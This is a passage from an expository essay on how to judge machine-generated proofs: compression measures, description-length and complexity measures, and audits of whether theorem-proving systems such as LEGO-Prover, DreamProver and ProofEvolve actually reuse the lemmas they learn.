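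The score works much less well on a single proof. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial can pass closer to them, but it follows the random scatter, so it predicts new points badly. He concedes that for someone who wanted to understand only those 22 points, his account favours the tenth-degree polynomial over the quadratic with a list of errors. Similarly, the shortest description of one machine proof may depend on accidents of the search. These accidents tend to differ across many proofs, which leaves the common methods to compress.

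### What one lemma saves

Suppose that a passage of b symbols occurs k times in a collection of proofs. Written out each time, it takes kb symbols. If an editor extracts it as a lemma, the collection contains the passage once, plus a citation of c symbols at each use, for a total of b + kc. The saving is

kb − (b + kc) = k(b − c) − b.

With b = 40 and c = 3, five uses of a passage take 200 symbols before compression and 55 after, which saves 145. Two uses save 34. A single use adds 3 symbols, because the passage is still written out in full and the citation is added to it.

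The score therefore rewards repetition, which is only loosely related to importance. The colouring argument for the chessboard uses its colouring once, so stating the colouring as a separate lemma would add three symbols, although it would show the reader where the idea is. Extracting a 40-symbol routine for clearing denominators that appears 20 times would save 700 symbols but might teach the reader nothing. A program that extracts lemmas only when the total falls would extract the routine and leave the colouring in the proof.

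Repetition is a serious problem in proofs written by solvers for logical formulas. *Apply All, Prove Once* describes such proofs as completely flat and often hundreds of millions of steps long, with the same pattern recurring under different variable names. An ordinary lemma can't capture the pattern because it is about particular variables, so the solver instead proves a lemma with placeholder variables once. Each time it uses the lemma, it specifies the variables to substitute, so c is roughly the length of the substitution.

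### How Stitch builds a library

The formula gives the value of a lemma that someone has already proposed. Library-learning programs also search for the lemmas, or for the functions that play the same role in computer programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) present one called Stitch in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*. Their worked example has three short programs, which contain the expressions

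3 + (2 + 4) × 2,
3 + 4 × (3 + x), and
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)).

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in piece by piece. The unfinished pattern 3 + □, where □ can be anything, fits four places, two of them in the second expression. Replacing the □ with a product gives 3 + □ × □, which fits only three. Filling in a pattern never adds places, so the total size of the expressions it fits is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. Stitch discards an unfinished pattern once this limit falls below the best saving found so far, which lets it find the best pattern without trying every one.

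In the example, Stitch finds the function f(α, β) = 3 + α × β and rewrites the expressions as f(2 + 4, 2), f(4, 3 + x) and 2 × f(x, 2 + 1). It then runs again on the rewritten programs, so later functions can build on earlier ones.

The score is the lemma formula with two adjustments. The values for α and β save nothing, because each use has to supply its own. But if a function uses the same value twice, each call has to write it only once. If each symbol counts as one, f saves two symbols in each of three places and takes five to define, a net saving of one. The simpler function g(α) = 3 + α saves one symbol in each of four places and takes three to define, also a net saving of one. Bowers and colleagues present f as the optimal choice, but by this count it ties with g. The collection is too small to show which pattern is the real one.

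In their main experiment, Bowers and colleagues used eight sets of 250 programs that draw objects or build towers from blocks. Stitch learned at most ten functions from 80 per cent of each set, and they then measured how much those functions shortened the other 20 per cent. They repeated this 50 times with different splits. The unseen programs became between 2.55 (castles) and 11.57 (nuts and bolts) times smaller. The programs Stitch had learned from shrank only slightly more, by factors of 2.57 and 12.00. The largest relative gap was for bridges, where the unseen programs became 3.78 times smaller and the others 4.36 times smaller.

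They also compared Stitch with DreamCoder, an earlier system that alternates between solving problems and extracting functions from its solutions. On DreamCoder's own problems, Stitch usually compressed at least as well and ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Stitch sometimes did worse on programs that process lists, because DreamCoder can learn functions that take other functions as inputs. On the larger drawing and tower sets, DreamCoder found no functions.

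Testing a library on unseen programs is better than counting the length of one proof, because a library of coincidental patterns would shorten the programs it came from but do little for others. Stitch is given each new program already finished and only rewrites it, so the test still doesn't measure transfer. The results show that the functions recur in solutions, but not that knowing them would help someone find a solution.

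Stitch also compares only the written form of programs. The expressions 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, as does shifting the binary digits of 3 one place to the left, but Stitch can't detect the shared operation unless another program rewrites them first. This problem would be worse for proofs. The standard proof that some positions of the 15-puzzle are unreachable uses a quantity that no move changes, much like the colouring argument for dominoes, yet the two proofs share almost no lines.

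### Compressed code and human preferences

The shortest program is often unreadable. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) mention Perl golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest Perl program for a task, with famously incomprehensible results. To avoid rewarding such code, they measure length with a language model. If the model gives a token probability p based on the text before it, that token adds log₂(1/p) bits to the program's length. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds ten. Cryptic code can therefore total more bits than idiomatic code, even when it has fewer tokens.

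Their system, Librarian, takes groups of programs and proposes eight ways to rewrite each group with shared functions. Among the rewrites that pass at least as many tests as the original, it keeps the one with the smallest total length, counting the library plus each program given the library. On ten collections of competition programs, the total fell to 53 per cent of the original in bits and 66 per cent in tokens. Programs called each library function about five times on average, but 38 per cent of the functions were used only once. By the lemma formula, a function used once should add symbols. Librarian can still keep such a function because it compares complete rewrites and doesn't require each function to shorten the total.

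Kovačič and colleagues then asked four people to choose between two rewrites of the same programs, for 19 sets of programs. The bit cost agreed with these choices better than the other measures did, and the token count was also a reasonable guide. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The four judges had co-written the paper, although they did not know the scores. Each pair contained the rewrites with the highest and lowest bit cost, which makes agreement easier than it would be between two similar rewrites. The judges were also told to give most weight to whether the functions could be reused in other programs, so the study measured opinions about reusability, whereas Scalabrino and colleagues measured comprehension.

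A more direct test used new problems. Kovačič and colleagues added their sampling and ranking to an existing library-learning system and gave the resulting functions to a language model. The model solved 69.9 per cent of drawing problems and 94.7 per cent of date problems, compared with 49.3 and 90.2 per cent using the original system's library. The problems were very simple, and the change also gave the system several candidate libraries to choose from, so the improvement may not be due entirely to compression. Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that compression may not track reuse.

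The language model also introduces a bias. Code compresses well partly because it resembles the model's training data, which probably helps the measure match programmers' taste. A proof that depends on an unfamiliar idea needs extra bits to encode the idea at least once, and may score worse than a routine proof of about the same length.

### Compression in a mathematical library

Proofs in a mature library already share many definitions and lemmas. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured the effect of this sharing in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. They define an entry's wrapped length as the number of tokens in it as written. Its unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after replacing every reference by what it stands for, until no references remain. An entry that refers twice to something of unwrapped length 10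 and once to something of length 5 has an unwrapped length of 25.

They also record the depth of an entry, which is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to primitives. The typical wrapped length stays roughly between 50 and 120 tokens at depths from 0 to 300, while the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The largest entry, from algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Decimal notation compresses numbers in a similar way, since writing a million takes seven digits instead of a million strokes.

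Aksenov and colleagues conclude that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from the mass of valid deductions. Most valid deductions would resist compression. For example, a typical statement that a large logical formula has no solution is easy to write down, but complexity theorists believe that its shortest proof is exponentially long, whatever definitions are used. So if nobody can compress a machine proof, the theorem may have no short explanation.

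In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) conclude that AI systems exploring mathematics should look for compressible developments, which are the most likely to be fruitful and possible to explain. They also note that a self-contained structure of reusable lemmas seems harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra, so comparing compression scores across fields could be unfair to analysis.

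Two ratios turn these lengths into scores. Reductive compression is an entry's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length. It is high wherever definitions save a lot of writing, even if the entry itself adds no compression. One Mathlib abbreviation has seven tokens and unwraps to 10⁴⁸ symbols, a ratio above 10⁴⁷, because it refers to something built on many layers of definitions. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that such entries add little compression of their own, and they regard identifying the entries responsible for the compression as an open problem.

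Deductive compression is the wrapped length of the proof divided by that of the statement. It is meant to pick out interesting theorems, which often have short statements and long proofs. However, logicians can construct theorems that score extremely high and interest almost nobody, such as the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols, where k is huge but has a short description. The ratio is also unsuitable for judging cleanup, because shortening a proof lowers its score. For a theorem with a 50-token statement, cutting the proof from 1,500 tokens to 800 lowers the score from 30 to 16, so the raw version of a machine solution would rank above the tidy one.

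Unwrapped length also ignores order. Two proofs that use the same lemmas the same number of times have identical records, even if they use them in different ways. So this measure could not detect a change that addressed Poincaré's complaint about steps in a seemingly arbitrary order. Aksenov and colleagues propose a refinement that gives more weight to entries that other valuable entries depend on. They say their measures have not yet been systematically compared with human judgements of interest.

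### Separating structure from shortness

Description length alone can't distinguish a text full of structure from one full of noise. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is low for an alternating sequence, but close to the maximum for a record of coin flips, even though the record contains nothing to learn. Several measures are designed to isolate the part of the description that captures structure.

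Andrey Kolmogorov's structure function describes x in two steps. One step specifies a set S of texts that share some pattern with x. The other says which member of S is x, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of texts in S. For each budget α,

h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

A larger budget allows a more detailed pattern and leaves less to specify afterwards. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is the smallest budget at which the two steps have a total length of about K(x). For coin flips, S can be the set of all sequences of that length. Describing this set takes almost no budget, so the sophistication is close to zero. It is also close to zero for the alternating sequence, because its whole description is tiny. A text has high sophistication only if its pattern needs a long description.

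Neither measure takes account of how long a program runs, which is a fatal omission for proofs. A short program can list all texts in order of length, run the checker on each, and print the first that is a proof of a given theorem. Apart from the theorem's statement, the program is the same every time. The shortest proof of any theorem therefore satisfies

K(proof) ≤ length of the statement + a constant,

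even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. Its sophistication is low too, because S can be the set that contains only that proof. By these measures, a great discovery and a routine exercise with equally long statements could look the same.

Charles Bennett's logical depth also accounts for running time. Among the programs that print x and are nearly as short as possible, it is the running time of the fastest. A text is deep if every such program has to run for a long time, so a short solution that hides a long search may be deep. But depth measures how much computation went into the text, and a reader benefits only if the text conveys what that computation found. Compression by definitions does not hide a long computation because, as Aksenov and colleagues point out, expanding the definitions takes time at most proportional to the length of the result. A text that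 compresses well in this way is therefore shallow.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), builds the time limit into the two-part code. It considers only models that an observer with limited computing power can run, and selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. Epiplexity is the information in that model, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable given that model. The split depends on the observer. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has a short description, but an observer who doesn't know the starting value and can't search for it sees only noise.

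The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and plot its loss, the average number of bits it needs for each new token. The estimate is the area between this curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. For coin flips the loss never falls, and for the alternating sequence it falls almost at once, so both areas are close to zero.

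Epiplexity can depend on the order of the data, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which is essentially unaffected by it. Finzi and colleagues found that some orderings make the data harder to predict during training, but the network learns more structure and does better on new tasks. A measure like this could in principle detect a cleanup that only reorganises a proof. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. Measuring it also requires enough text to train a network, which a single proof doesn't provide, and the observer it describes is that network.

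| Measure | What it counts | Whether a program can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part length, given library | Library plus rewritten proofs | Yes |
| Two-part length, best library | The same, minimised over possible libraries | Usually only approximately, because there are too many libraries |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Shortest program that prints the text | No, but any compression program gives an upper limit |
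| Sophistication | The part of a near-shortest description that states the pattern | No |
| Logical depth | Running time of the fastest near-shortest program | No |
| Epiplexity | Structure that a limited observer can extract | Estimates come from training neural networks |

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld claims that understanding consists in compression, which is a stronger claim than that compression is a sign of understanding. On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more of the relevant information from an accurate and shorter description. They remember the description and need a process for working out the rest.

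His main example is a proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it proves only valid conclusions. A fellow graduate student memorised such a proof word for word to save time in an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. An experienced logician can write out the same proof from much less, by remembering the rules of the system and the fact that the proof is an induction on the length of derivations, and filling in the rest.

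This resembles the view of Avigad and of Delarivière and Van Kerkhove that understanding is a set of abilities. Someone suggested to Wilkenfeld that useful abilities alone explain his examples and compression adds nothing. He replies that understanding has to produce new information from old, so it matters how much new information is produced from a given amount of old. Being able to derive one new consequence of a theory should not count the same as being able to produce whole new proofs. The later paper *Compressing Graphs* combines his view with the rival one by proposing that what a person understands has the form of a compressible graph of connected parts.

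One objection is that the length of a description depends on the language. Wilkenfeld replies that the choice matters little if the language is expressive and the data are rich enough. The theorem behind this, as Finzi and colleagues explain, is that switching programming languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every text by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages. But the constant is roughly the length of a translator between them, which can be far longer than a single proof. In Lean, for example, one of ProofOptimizer's proofs has only 11 tokens because the language already contains commands that do the algebra. If someone added a command that decides domino problems, the chessboard theorem would have a one-token proof, and readers would learn nothing from it. An evaluator could include the command's length in L(H), but would then have to decide how much of the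 rest of Lean to include as well.

Another objection is that compression can be purely symbolic. A student could notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a rule for that run and memorise the rest. This would shorten the description without adding to the student's understanding. Wilkenfeld agrees, but says that what counts is whatever would actually enable a person to reconstruct the information, and people hardly ever store proofs that way.

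This is a reasonable defence of his account, but it removes most of the support for measuring understanding by the length of a text. Only the description in the reader's head has to be short. The comment "colour the squares and count" lengthens the chessboard proof but leaves the reader with almost nothing to remember. A dense proof may be so hard to rebuild that the reader has to memorise all of it. On Wilkenfeld's account, the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest note from which a given reader can rebuild the solution, and finding it requires testing that reader. Experiments that give an AI model a cheat sheet with a size limit come closer to measuring this than any token count does.

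The account also explains why a short proof, such as the two-sentence proof of the triangle inequality, can disappoint. Someone who remembers the key expression will do well in an exam that asks for the proof, but remembering it doesn't help them explain how anyone could have thought of it, because the proof leaves out the search that found it.

### The chessboard on growing boards

On a 4 by 4 board, the case tree was shorter than the colouring argument. The comparison changes on larger n by n boards, with n even and two opposite corners missing. Michael Alekhnovich proved in 2004 that resolution proofs for these boards, and therefore the case trees, grow exponentially. A domino tiling is a perfect matching, meaning that it pairs each square with a neighbour, and *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) establishes exponential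 bounds for related matching problems.

The colouring argument stays the same length, apart from the digits of n. In the two-part code, H contains the fact that a region with unequal numbers of the two colours has no tiling, and the proof for each board only cites it and gives the counts, n²/2 and n²/2 − 2. With the earlier values b = 40 and c = 3, proofs for 100 boards would take 340 symbols.

Extracting lemmas from the case tree also makes the proof much shorter, but it doesn't lead to the colouring. Different branches often leave the same squares uncovered, so an editor can prove once that this region has no tiling and cite the result wherever the region recurs. When the scan reaches a given square, the dominoes already placed can extend over at most the next n squares. That allows at most 2ⁿ different remaining regions at each of the n² positions, or n² × 2ⁿ lemmas in all, which is 16,384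 for the 8 by 8 board and 102,400 for the 10 by 10. On large boards this is a tiny fraction of the number of branches, and many of the lemmas are used many times. But the reader gets thousands of facts about particular leftover shapes, and their number still grows exponentially with n.

The rate of growth is therefore more informative than the length on any one board. Exponential growth shows that the solution has no argument that carries over from one board to the next with little added length. Slow growth is necessary for a strategy like the colouring argument, but not sufficient. The modular-arithmetic proofs in *Apply All, Prove Once* also grow slowly, whether or not a reader could learn from them.

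The measurement has to use the proof that the checker reads, not a program that generates it. A few lines of code can print the case tree for any n by trying each placement and backing up when stuck. The Kolmogorov complexity of the tree therefore grows no faster than the number of digits in n, just like that of the colouring argument. This is fair in a sense, since the code contains a method that works on every board, but that method is exhaustive search, which becomes unusable as the boards grow. To distinguish the tree from the colouring argument, a measure has to include a time limit, as epiplexity does.

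Growth can be measured here because the theorem has a version for every even n. Many machine solutions prove a single statement with no such parameter. For those, an evaluator would have to construct related problems by hand and look for the parts of the solution that recur in their proofs.

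## Reuse of extracted lemmas

Lemma reuse means using a lemma extracted from one solution to solve a different problem. To test for it, an editor or a program extracts lemmas from a solution and stores them in a library. A prover then attempts new problems with the library available, and the evaluator counts how often its solutions use a stored lemma and how many more problems it solves than it does without the library. The test needs no human readers. It is harder to pass than the test of Stitch's functions on unseen programs, because Stitch only rewrote existing programs, while the prover has to find its solutions.

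### Counting reuse

Many provers split a problem into steps and state each step as a lemma. Using such a lemma in the solution it was made for is not reuse, so Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, count a lemma as reused n times only if it appears in n + 1 solutions.

Verbatim reuse means that the exact text of the lemma appears in both solutions. Reuse by name means that both contain the lemma's name, which allows for changes in spacing or comments but can also pick up a different lemma with the same name. Adapted reuse means that a solution contains an edited version of the lemma. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, measure adaptation with a modified edit distance. If a lemma has N tokens, let d be the smallest number of them that someone would have to delete or replace to make the lemma appear in the solution, with insertions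 costing nothing. Written as a similarity, the score is

1 − d/N,

which is 1 for a verbatim copy. A lemma of 20 tokens that needs five changes scores 0.75. Any two proofs in the same language share some symbols, so a score means little until the evaluator compares it with the scores of lemmas that the prover never saw.

These counts don't show that the library helped, since the prover might have solved the same problems without it. The control is to run the same prover with the same budget but give each problem its own library. The prover can still invent lemmas and retry failed ones, but it can't take a lemma from another problem. The difference in the number of problems solved is the effect of sharing. Removing the whole library system is a worse control, because it also removes any retries or extra computation that came with the library.

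### The first audit of LEGO-Prover

LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Its prover breaks the informal proof into steps, requests lemmas that might help, retrieves stored lemmas that look relevant, and writes a formal proof. Its evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones to make them more useful. The LEGO-Prover paper reports that the system solved 45.5 per cent of the miniF2F test problems, against 38.5 per cent for Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that turns the informal proof directly into a formal one. The paper attributes the improvement to a growing library of reusable skills.

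Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked this against the developers' released logs, which cover the 495 successful solutions from four runs. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6 per cent, were among the prover's inputs when it produced a successful solution. Only one lemma appeared verbatim in two solutions. Six lemma names appeared in two solutions, and no lemma appeared in three, even by name.

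The logs did not rule out two other ways the library could have helped. The prover could have adapted lemmas without copying them, or the evolver could have reused lemmas to prove other lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed both possibilities by switching off sharing on 12 randomly chosen problems, with 50 attempts per problem and two trials. The version without sharing solved only one problem fewer. Where only the version with sharing succeeded, the stored lemmas that might have helped were all very basic, such as a² ≥ 0.

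Twelve problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and they provide little material for building a library. The control was also imperfect, because the evolver still had access to the statements of other problems. But if the library were responsible for the system's success, it should have made a larger difference.

The same audit found a similar pattern in TroVE, a system that learns Python functions for solving word problems. TroVE answered 3,201 test questions and kept 15 functions. It reused two of them, a perfect-square test and a primality test, in correct solutions, three times in total. With reuse disabled and the number of attempts unchanged, TroVE did better on three of the four subjects tested, and the improvement was statistically significant in two.

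### Why it looked like a library

LEGO-Prover was designed to build a library. The library grew, and the system solved more problems than its rivals. Its developers also ran ablations, which remove part of a system to see what it contributes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call the developers' claims sensible, but point out that they relied on accuracy without checking whether solutions shared lemmas, and that their ablations removed too much at once.

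Another possible explanation for the higher accuracy is the request system. When the prover wrote a lemma that Isabelle rejected, the lemma went into a database of requests and the evolver tried to prove it again. This self-correction on a single problem would help even if none of the lemmas were useful for other problems. It also produces a large store of lemmas.

The 2025 audit tested adaptation directly, using three newer language models. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a retrieved lemma verbatim and 47 contained the name of one. But no lemma appeared verbatim in more than one solution with any of the models. One lemma's name appeared in two solutions, but this did not count as reuse, because the lemma was in a faulty step that a hand-written repair rule had replaced before Isabelle accepted the proof.

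Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for adapted reuse by comparing the lemmas the prover had seen with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had produced but not shown it. At high similarity scores, the lemmas it had seen were more likely to resemble a solution, which is evidence that the prover adapted them. The difference vanished when a lemma had to resemble two solutions. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with more than one problem. Retrieval also limited reuse, since some problems never received a lemma that any other problem received.

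The developers compared the systems at an equal number of attempts, but one LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over three trials.

| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computation |
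|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

With equal attempts, LEGO-Prover beats Draft-Sketch-Prove in every row but the first. With equal computation, any lead it has is within the variation between trials. The samples for the stronger models are small (5 per cent of the test set is about 12 problems), so the individual figures are rough. A library might also need time to become useful, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave Draft-Sketch-Prove enough extra attempts to match all the computation LEGO-Prover used. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did as well or better, to within one standard deviation.

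The audits show that LEGO-Prover did not build a reusable library, but not whether its problems allowed lemmas to be reused. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through TroVE's benchmark by hand and suspected that the questions were too varied and that standard Python libraries already covered what the questions had in common. A reuse count of zero can therefore reflect the choice of problems as much as the quality of the lemmas.

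### DreamProver's smaller library

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) responds to the audits with a system that works on one field at a time and tries to make its lemmas general before storing them. The system alternates between two stages. In the wake stage, it attempts about 100 training problems in Lean, breaking the hard ones into smaller theorems. In the sleep stage, it groups theorems with similar meanings and, for each group, asks a language model for a general lemma that would help prove its members. It keeps a proposed lemma only if its logical structure resembles that of a theorem in the group and Lean accepts a proof of it. When the library is full, the system drops the least-used lemmas. After five cycles, each library has fewer than 100 lemmas, few enough to show the model all of them at once.

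The table shows what happened on separate test problems, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the underlying model.

| Field | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that use the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

Zhang and colleagues report that 58 per cent of the lemmas were reused, averaged over the three fields. They count a lemma as reused after a single use on a test problem, which is fair because the lemma came from the training problems. Repeated use is much rarer outside inequalities. The 29 reused lemmas in number theory were used only 37 times in total, so at least 21 of them were used exactly once, as were at least 15 of the 19 in combinatorics. The inequality lemmas were used 2.7 times each on average.

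In an ablation on 154 inequality problems, DreamProver solves 104 with its full library and 55 with none. Building the library in a single pass reduces the total to 76. Leaving out the grouping as well produces an oversized library and only 53 solutions, slightly fewer than with no library. A variant that retrieves lemmas in roughly the way LEGO-Prover does solves 61. So the benefit depends on selecting and generalising lemmas, and storing them alone helps little.

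The improvement from 55 to 104 probably overstates what a library adds to a good prover. Hilbert, which breaks problems down recursively and keeps no library, solves 89 of the same problems with the same underlying model, though it also uses a specialised prover. DreamProver without its library is therefore a weak baseline. The comparison also leaves out the tokens used to build the library. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, building the inequality library took a little over a third as many tokens as attempting the test problems. Using those tokens for further attempts would probably not have doubled the number of solutions, but the audits of LEGO-Prover are a good reason to check.

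In the published sample of lemmas, the inequality library contains Schur's inequality and Hölder's inequality, which students learn when they train for competitions. The number theory library includes Fermat's little theorem and the infinitude of the primes, and the combinatorics library includes Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients and the fact that equal sets have equal complements. Most of these are textbook results that the language model presumably knew before it saw any training problem. Their reuse shows that having the right standard results stated and proved in advance helps. It is little evidence that the machine solutions contained those results, because the model may have supplied them when asked to generalise.

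### Problems built from earlier lemmas

One way to ensure that lemmas can be reused is to design the problems around reuse. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that saves results even from failed attempts. When it proves a subgoal, it turns the variables and assumptions used in that proof into explicit parts of a general statement, has Lean check the result, and adds it to a library. It can later apply the statement to any goal that matches its conclusion. Any assumption it can't immediately satisfy becomes a new subgoal.

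ProofEvolve was tested for lemma reuse on synthetic families of problems in which each later target depends on lemmas that earlier targets establish. It solved 19.8 per cent of the targets when the library grew from one target to the next, and 7.3 per cent when the library was emptied before each target. Everything else stayed the same, so this is a proper no-sharing control, and the difference is evidence that the prover can find and apply a stored result.

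The design guarantees that useful lemmas exist, but the prover must still prove the earlier target, retrieve the right result and fit it to the new goal. About 80 per cent of the targets remained unsolved even with the growing library. Still, the construction makes some advantage from the library very likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a prover has an even chance of completing each layer of a three-layer problem. It succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time from scratch, and 50 per cent of the time if the library already contains the first two layers. Such a gap measures how well the prover reuses its earlier results, and would appear even if the lemmas were arbitrary statements with no interest outside the family. Testing whether lemmas from ordinary solutions are worth reusing requires problems that were not built from them.

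The second study in *ProofEvolve* comes closer to this. An open-weight language model attempted 9,968 competition-style theorems, and its 5,546 verified proofs became the library. The test set was the 744 theorems left from 1,000 other candidates after five language models screened out near copies of library entries. For each test theorem, the prover saw the eight most similar library entries and made one attempt. It solved 53.4 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent with no examples and 49.6 per cent with eight random ones. The control with random examples shows that the prover benefits from relevant proofs and not just from a longer prompt.

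Over three runs, the prover succeeded with relevant examples in 351 instances where the matching run without examples had failed. In 322 of these, the accepted proof did not copy any of the proofs shown. Ye and colleagues conclude that the library supplies reusable structure instead of ready-made answers. But the comparison ignores only comments and spacing, so a proof with one renamed variable would count as new. More importantly, 351 is a gross figure. A gain of 3.9 percentage points over 2,232 attempts is a net gain of about 87 instances, so in roughly 264 others the prover succeeded without examples and failed with them. Many of the 351 successes must therefore be luck, and the test doesn't identify which ones.

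The study also switched off the rest of the system. The prover couldn't cite library entries as lemmas and only saw them as worked examples, so any reuse was adapted reuse. One published case shows what this looks like. The task is to prove that

|x(x − 1)(x⁶ + 2x⁴ + 3x² + 4)| < 5/2

for x between 0 and 1. One of the retrieved examples proves that x − x² is at most 1/4 by pointing Lean to the fact that (x − 1/2)² is never negative. The new proof first works out that the product is never positive, which the examples don't do, and then uses the same square. Here the prover does seem to have adapted a technique. But while it succeeded in two of three runs with relevant examples and in none without examples, it also succeeded once with random ones.

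In a separate ablation on 60 Olympiad-level problems, Ye and colleagues disabled the step that applies stored results, and the average number solved fell from 32 to 14 with equal computation. The step can also apply results from earlier attempts at the same problem, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of sharing results between problems.

### Earlier scores for useful lemmas

Researchers were looking for reusable lemmas well before language models could propose them. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, searched the proofs of the HOL Light proof assistant, where mathematicians name only a tiny fraction of the statements that their proofs establish. One of their scores for a lemma i is

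Q(i) = U(i) × D(i) / S(i).

D(i) is the number of paths leading back from the lemma through its proof to axioms or named theorems, which roughly measures how hard it would be to prove again. U(i) is the number of paths leading forward from the lemma to named theorems, which measures how much depends on it. S(i) is the number of symbols in the statement. A lemma with D = 6, U = 4 and S = 8 scores 6 × 4 / 8 = 3, and one with the same D and U but a statement twice as long scores 1.5. The symbol-saving formula for compression also gives higher scores to lemmas that are used often, but it doesn't measure how hard a lemma is to prove. After choosing the best lemma, the program treats it as named and recalculates the scores, which stops it from choosing many near copies.

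Kaliszyk and Urban then measured whether the chosen lemmas helped automated provers, under three rules for which lemmas to allow. In the version they call "cheating", a prover can use lemmas from the theorem's own original proof, which may be one trivial step from the answer. Using the 14 best methods in each case, the share of theorems proved in HOL Light's core library rose from 63.1 to 76.5 per cent. In the "almost-honest" version, which excludes those lemmas, it rose only to 66.2 per cent, so about three quarters of the apparent benefit had come from lemmas in the theorem's own proof. The almost-honest version still uses later proofs to rank lemmas, so they also ran a fully honest version on every tenth theorem, using only what came before it. There the share rose from 61.7 to 64.8 per cent.

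The number of lemmas added also mattered. In a much larger library, built for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the success rate was highest, at 36.8 per cent, with 60,000 added lemmas. It was 28.8 per cent with none and 21.0 per cent with all of the million or so candidates.

Kaliszyk and Urban looked at theorems that only the new lemmas had made provable and found that some of the helpful lemmas were close to trivial. One proof used three of them, including −1 × −1 = 1. Other proofs contained no new lemmas. The new lemmas had improved the program that selects relevant theorems, so it chose better from the old ones. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have credited the lemmas with both kinds of improvement.

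*REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to extract from a proof the parts that a person would state as separate theorems. On unseen proofs, the network recovered 19.6 per cent of the theorems that people had used. In the Metamath library, it found 16 new theorems, which the rewritten proofs used an average of 733.5 times each. A prover trained on the rewritten library also proved more test theorems, and often used the new theorems to do so.

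The network's agreement with human choices shows that it has learned something about how people organise proofs, though it misses about four in five of their theorems. The 733.5 uses are in existing proofs, so they measure repetition, as a compression score does. Only the improvement on test theorems concerns new problems. That improvement depends on retraining the prover, so the rewritten proofs may have helped as training examples as well as through the theorems they cite.

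### What a reuse count can measure

Reuse on new problems, with a no-sharing control, is good evidence that part of a solution is useful beyond its first problem. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a prover needs only a lemma's statement to apply it, not its proof. If a cleanup only rewrites a lemma's proof, adds comments or improves the order of the steps, the statements in the library don't change, and neither does the reuse count. The test does respond to cleanup that extracts or generalizes lemmas, such as Krympa's replacement of part of an equation with a new variable. To measure that effect, an evaluator could give one copy of a prover the lemmas from the raw version and another copy the lemmas from the cleaned-up version, and run both on the same new problems.

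The result also depends on the prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues observe that a weak reasoner can't benefit from even an excellent library, while a powerful one can work everything out from first principles without it. A strong model might never cite Schur's inequality because it can prove it again in a line or two, but the lemma could still help a student.

Frequent reuse doesn't distinguish an insight from a routine helper, as the chessboard shows. Each lemma extracted from the case tree for the 8 by 8 board covers one leftover region. If we restore the missing top corner and remove another square of the same colour from the top row, many of the same regions recur lower down the board, so the new proof can cite many of the old lemmas verbatim. The colouring argument contributes a single lemma, which the new proof cites once, so the case tree gets far more citations. On a 10 by 10 board,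 the scan leaves regions ten squares wide, so the old case-tree lemmas no longer match, but the colouring lemma still applies. The choice of new problems therefore determines which solution looks more valuable, and an evaluator who chooses them after seeing the lemmas can produce either result.

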